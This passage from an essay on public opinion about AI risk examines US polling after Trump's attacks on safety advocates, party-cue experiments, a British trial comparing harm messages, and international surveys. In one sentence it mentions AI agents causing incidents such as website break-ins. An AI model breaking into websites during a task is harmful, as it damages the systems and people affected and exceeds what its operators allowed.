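Comparing liberals with conservatives doesn't show whether Trump and his allies persuaded conservatives to discount the news. Conservatives' worry stayed level while liberals' rose, but that could also have happened because liberals became more worried when Trump said there was nothing to worry about. YouGov's two polls are also three years apart, which leaves plenty of time for other causes.

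The poll taken just after Trump's posts suggests that they did not immediately settle the matter for his own voters. Of the Republicans surveyed, 77 per cent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18 per cent disapproved and 42 per cent weren't sure. A longer campaign might win over many of the unsure, since they like Trump. Among all adults in the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI.

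The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may eventually provide a better baseline. The centre asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March, and a similar number in June and July, and reports the answers by party. A third round could show whether Republicans' views changed more after September than between the first two rounds, though it would not show why.

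### Experiments with parties and messages

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers could show everyone the same warning about AI, tell a random half that it came from engineers and the rest that it came from effective altruists, and compare the reactions. Experiments on other topics suggest that such cues can strongly affect opinions. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported that students judged a welfare policy largely by which party they were told supported it, even when the policy contradicted their usual views. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found in 2019 that many Republicans moved towards a policy when they learned Trump supported it, whether it was liberal or conservative. Those who knew least about politics were among the most likely to follow him.

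Party cues seem likely to work on AI, because it is complicated and many voters have no fixed opinion. But unlike welfare policy, AI agents can cause incidents such as website break-ins. If people keep reading about these incidents or suffering from them, party leaders will find them harder to explain away than a clause in a benefits bill.

The closest test on AI itself is an experiment in Toscano and Stone's survey. They asked each person about either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, chosen at random, and randomly gave that candidate one of three positions on AI. The candidate supported making companies liable for harm to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for the power plants that data centres need. People then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

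Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters. Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral about the other two positions, but they were more negative in the six states that the institute surveyed more heavily, five of them Republican. Toscano and Stone advise readers to be skeptical of people's predictions about their own votes. The experiment suggests that a Republican can regulate AI companies without offending Republican voters, but it did not test what happens when an opponent calls that Republican a doomer.

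They also showed people five statements about AI without saying who had made them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 35 per cent agreed with Sacks that the government should clear away red tape to help American companies win. Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation did worst, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing. The accelerationists' statements were therefore less popular than the warnings. No second group saw the names, so the results don't show how much knowing the speaker changes people's answers. Republicans might well have agreed more with Sacks's statement if they had known he worked for Trump.

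In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a preregistered trial comparing messages about different harms from AI. The 3,467 British adults who took part read about the harms and then reported how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index with 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction came last with 14. The index seems to measure each harm against the most effective one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than what they said they would do.

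The trial doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose headlines about extinction did make people more concerned about it. People can worry more about a threat without feeling able to do anything about it, and a nearby data centre gives them an obvious place to start. If Americans respond as the British did, Trump and Sacks are attacking the warning least likely to make people campaign. The labels might then matter more to politicians than to voters. When only 6 per cent of voters rank AI among their top issues, a Republican senator who privately worries about it loses few votes by keeping quiet, and avoids a fight with the president.

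### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34 per cent across all the countries and 16 per cent in South Korea. The United States has the most prominent AI companies and many of the best-known safety campaigners. Either might explain the difference, as might Americans' general distrust of institutions.

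Support for regulation is high elsewhere too. In polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 89 per cent of people wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Trump's quarrel with effective altruists can't explain that figure, and British voters don't divide into his supporters and opponents as Americans do.

The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. This is hard to reconcile with the rising alarm in American surveys. Opinion may have moved differently across countries, but such a steep fall may also reflect a change in the questions or in who answered them.

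Foreign polls could also help measure the effect of the American attacks. Conservative voters in Canada or Australia read about the same break-ins and resignations as American conservatives, but Trump isn't their leader. If pollsters asked both groups the same question several times, and worry fell only among the Americans, his campaign would be a likely cause.
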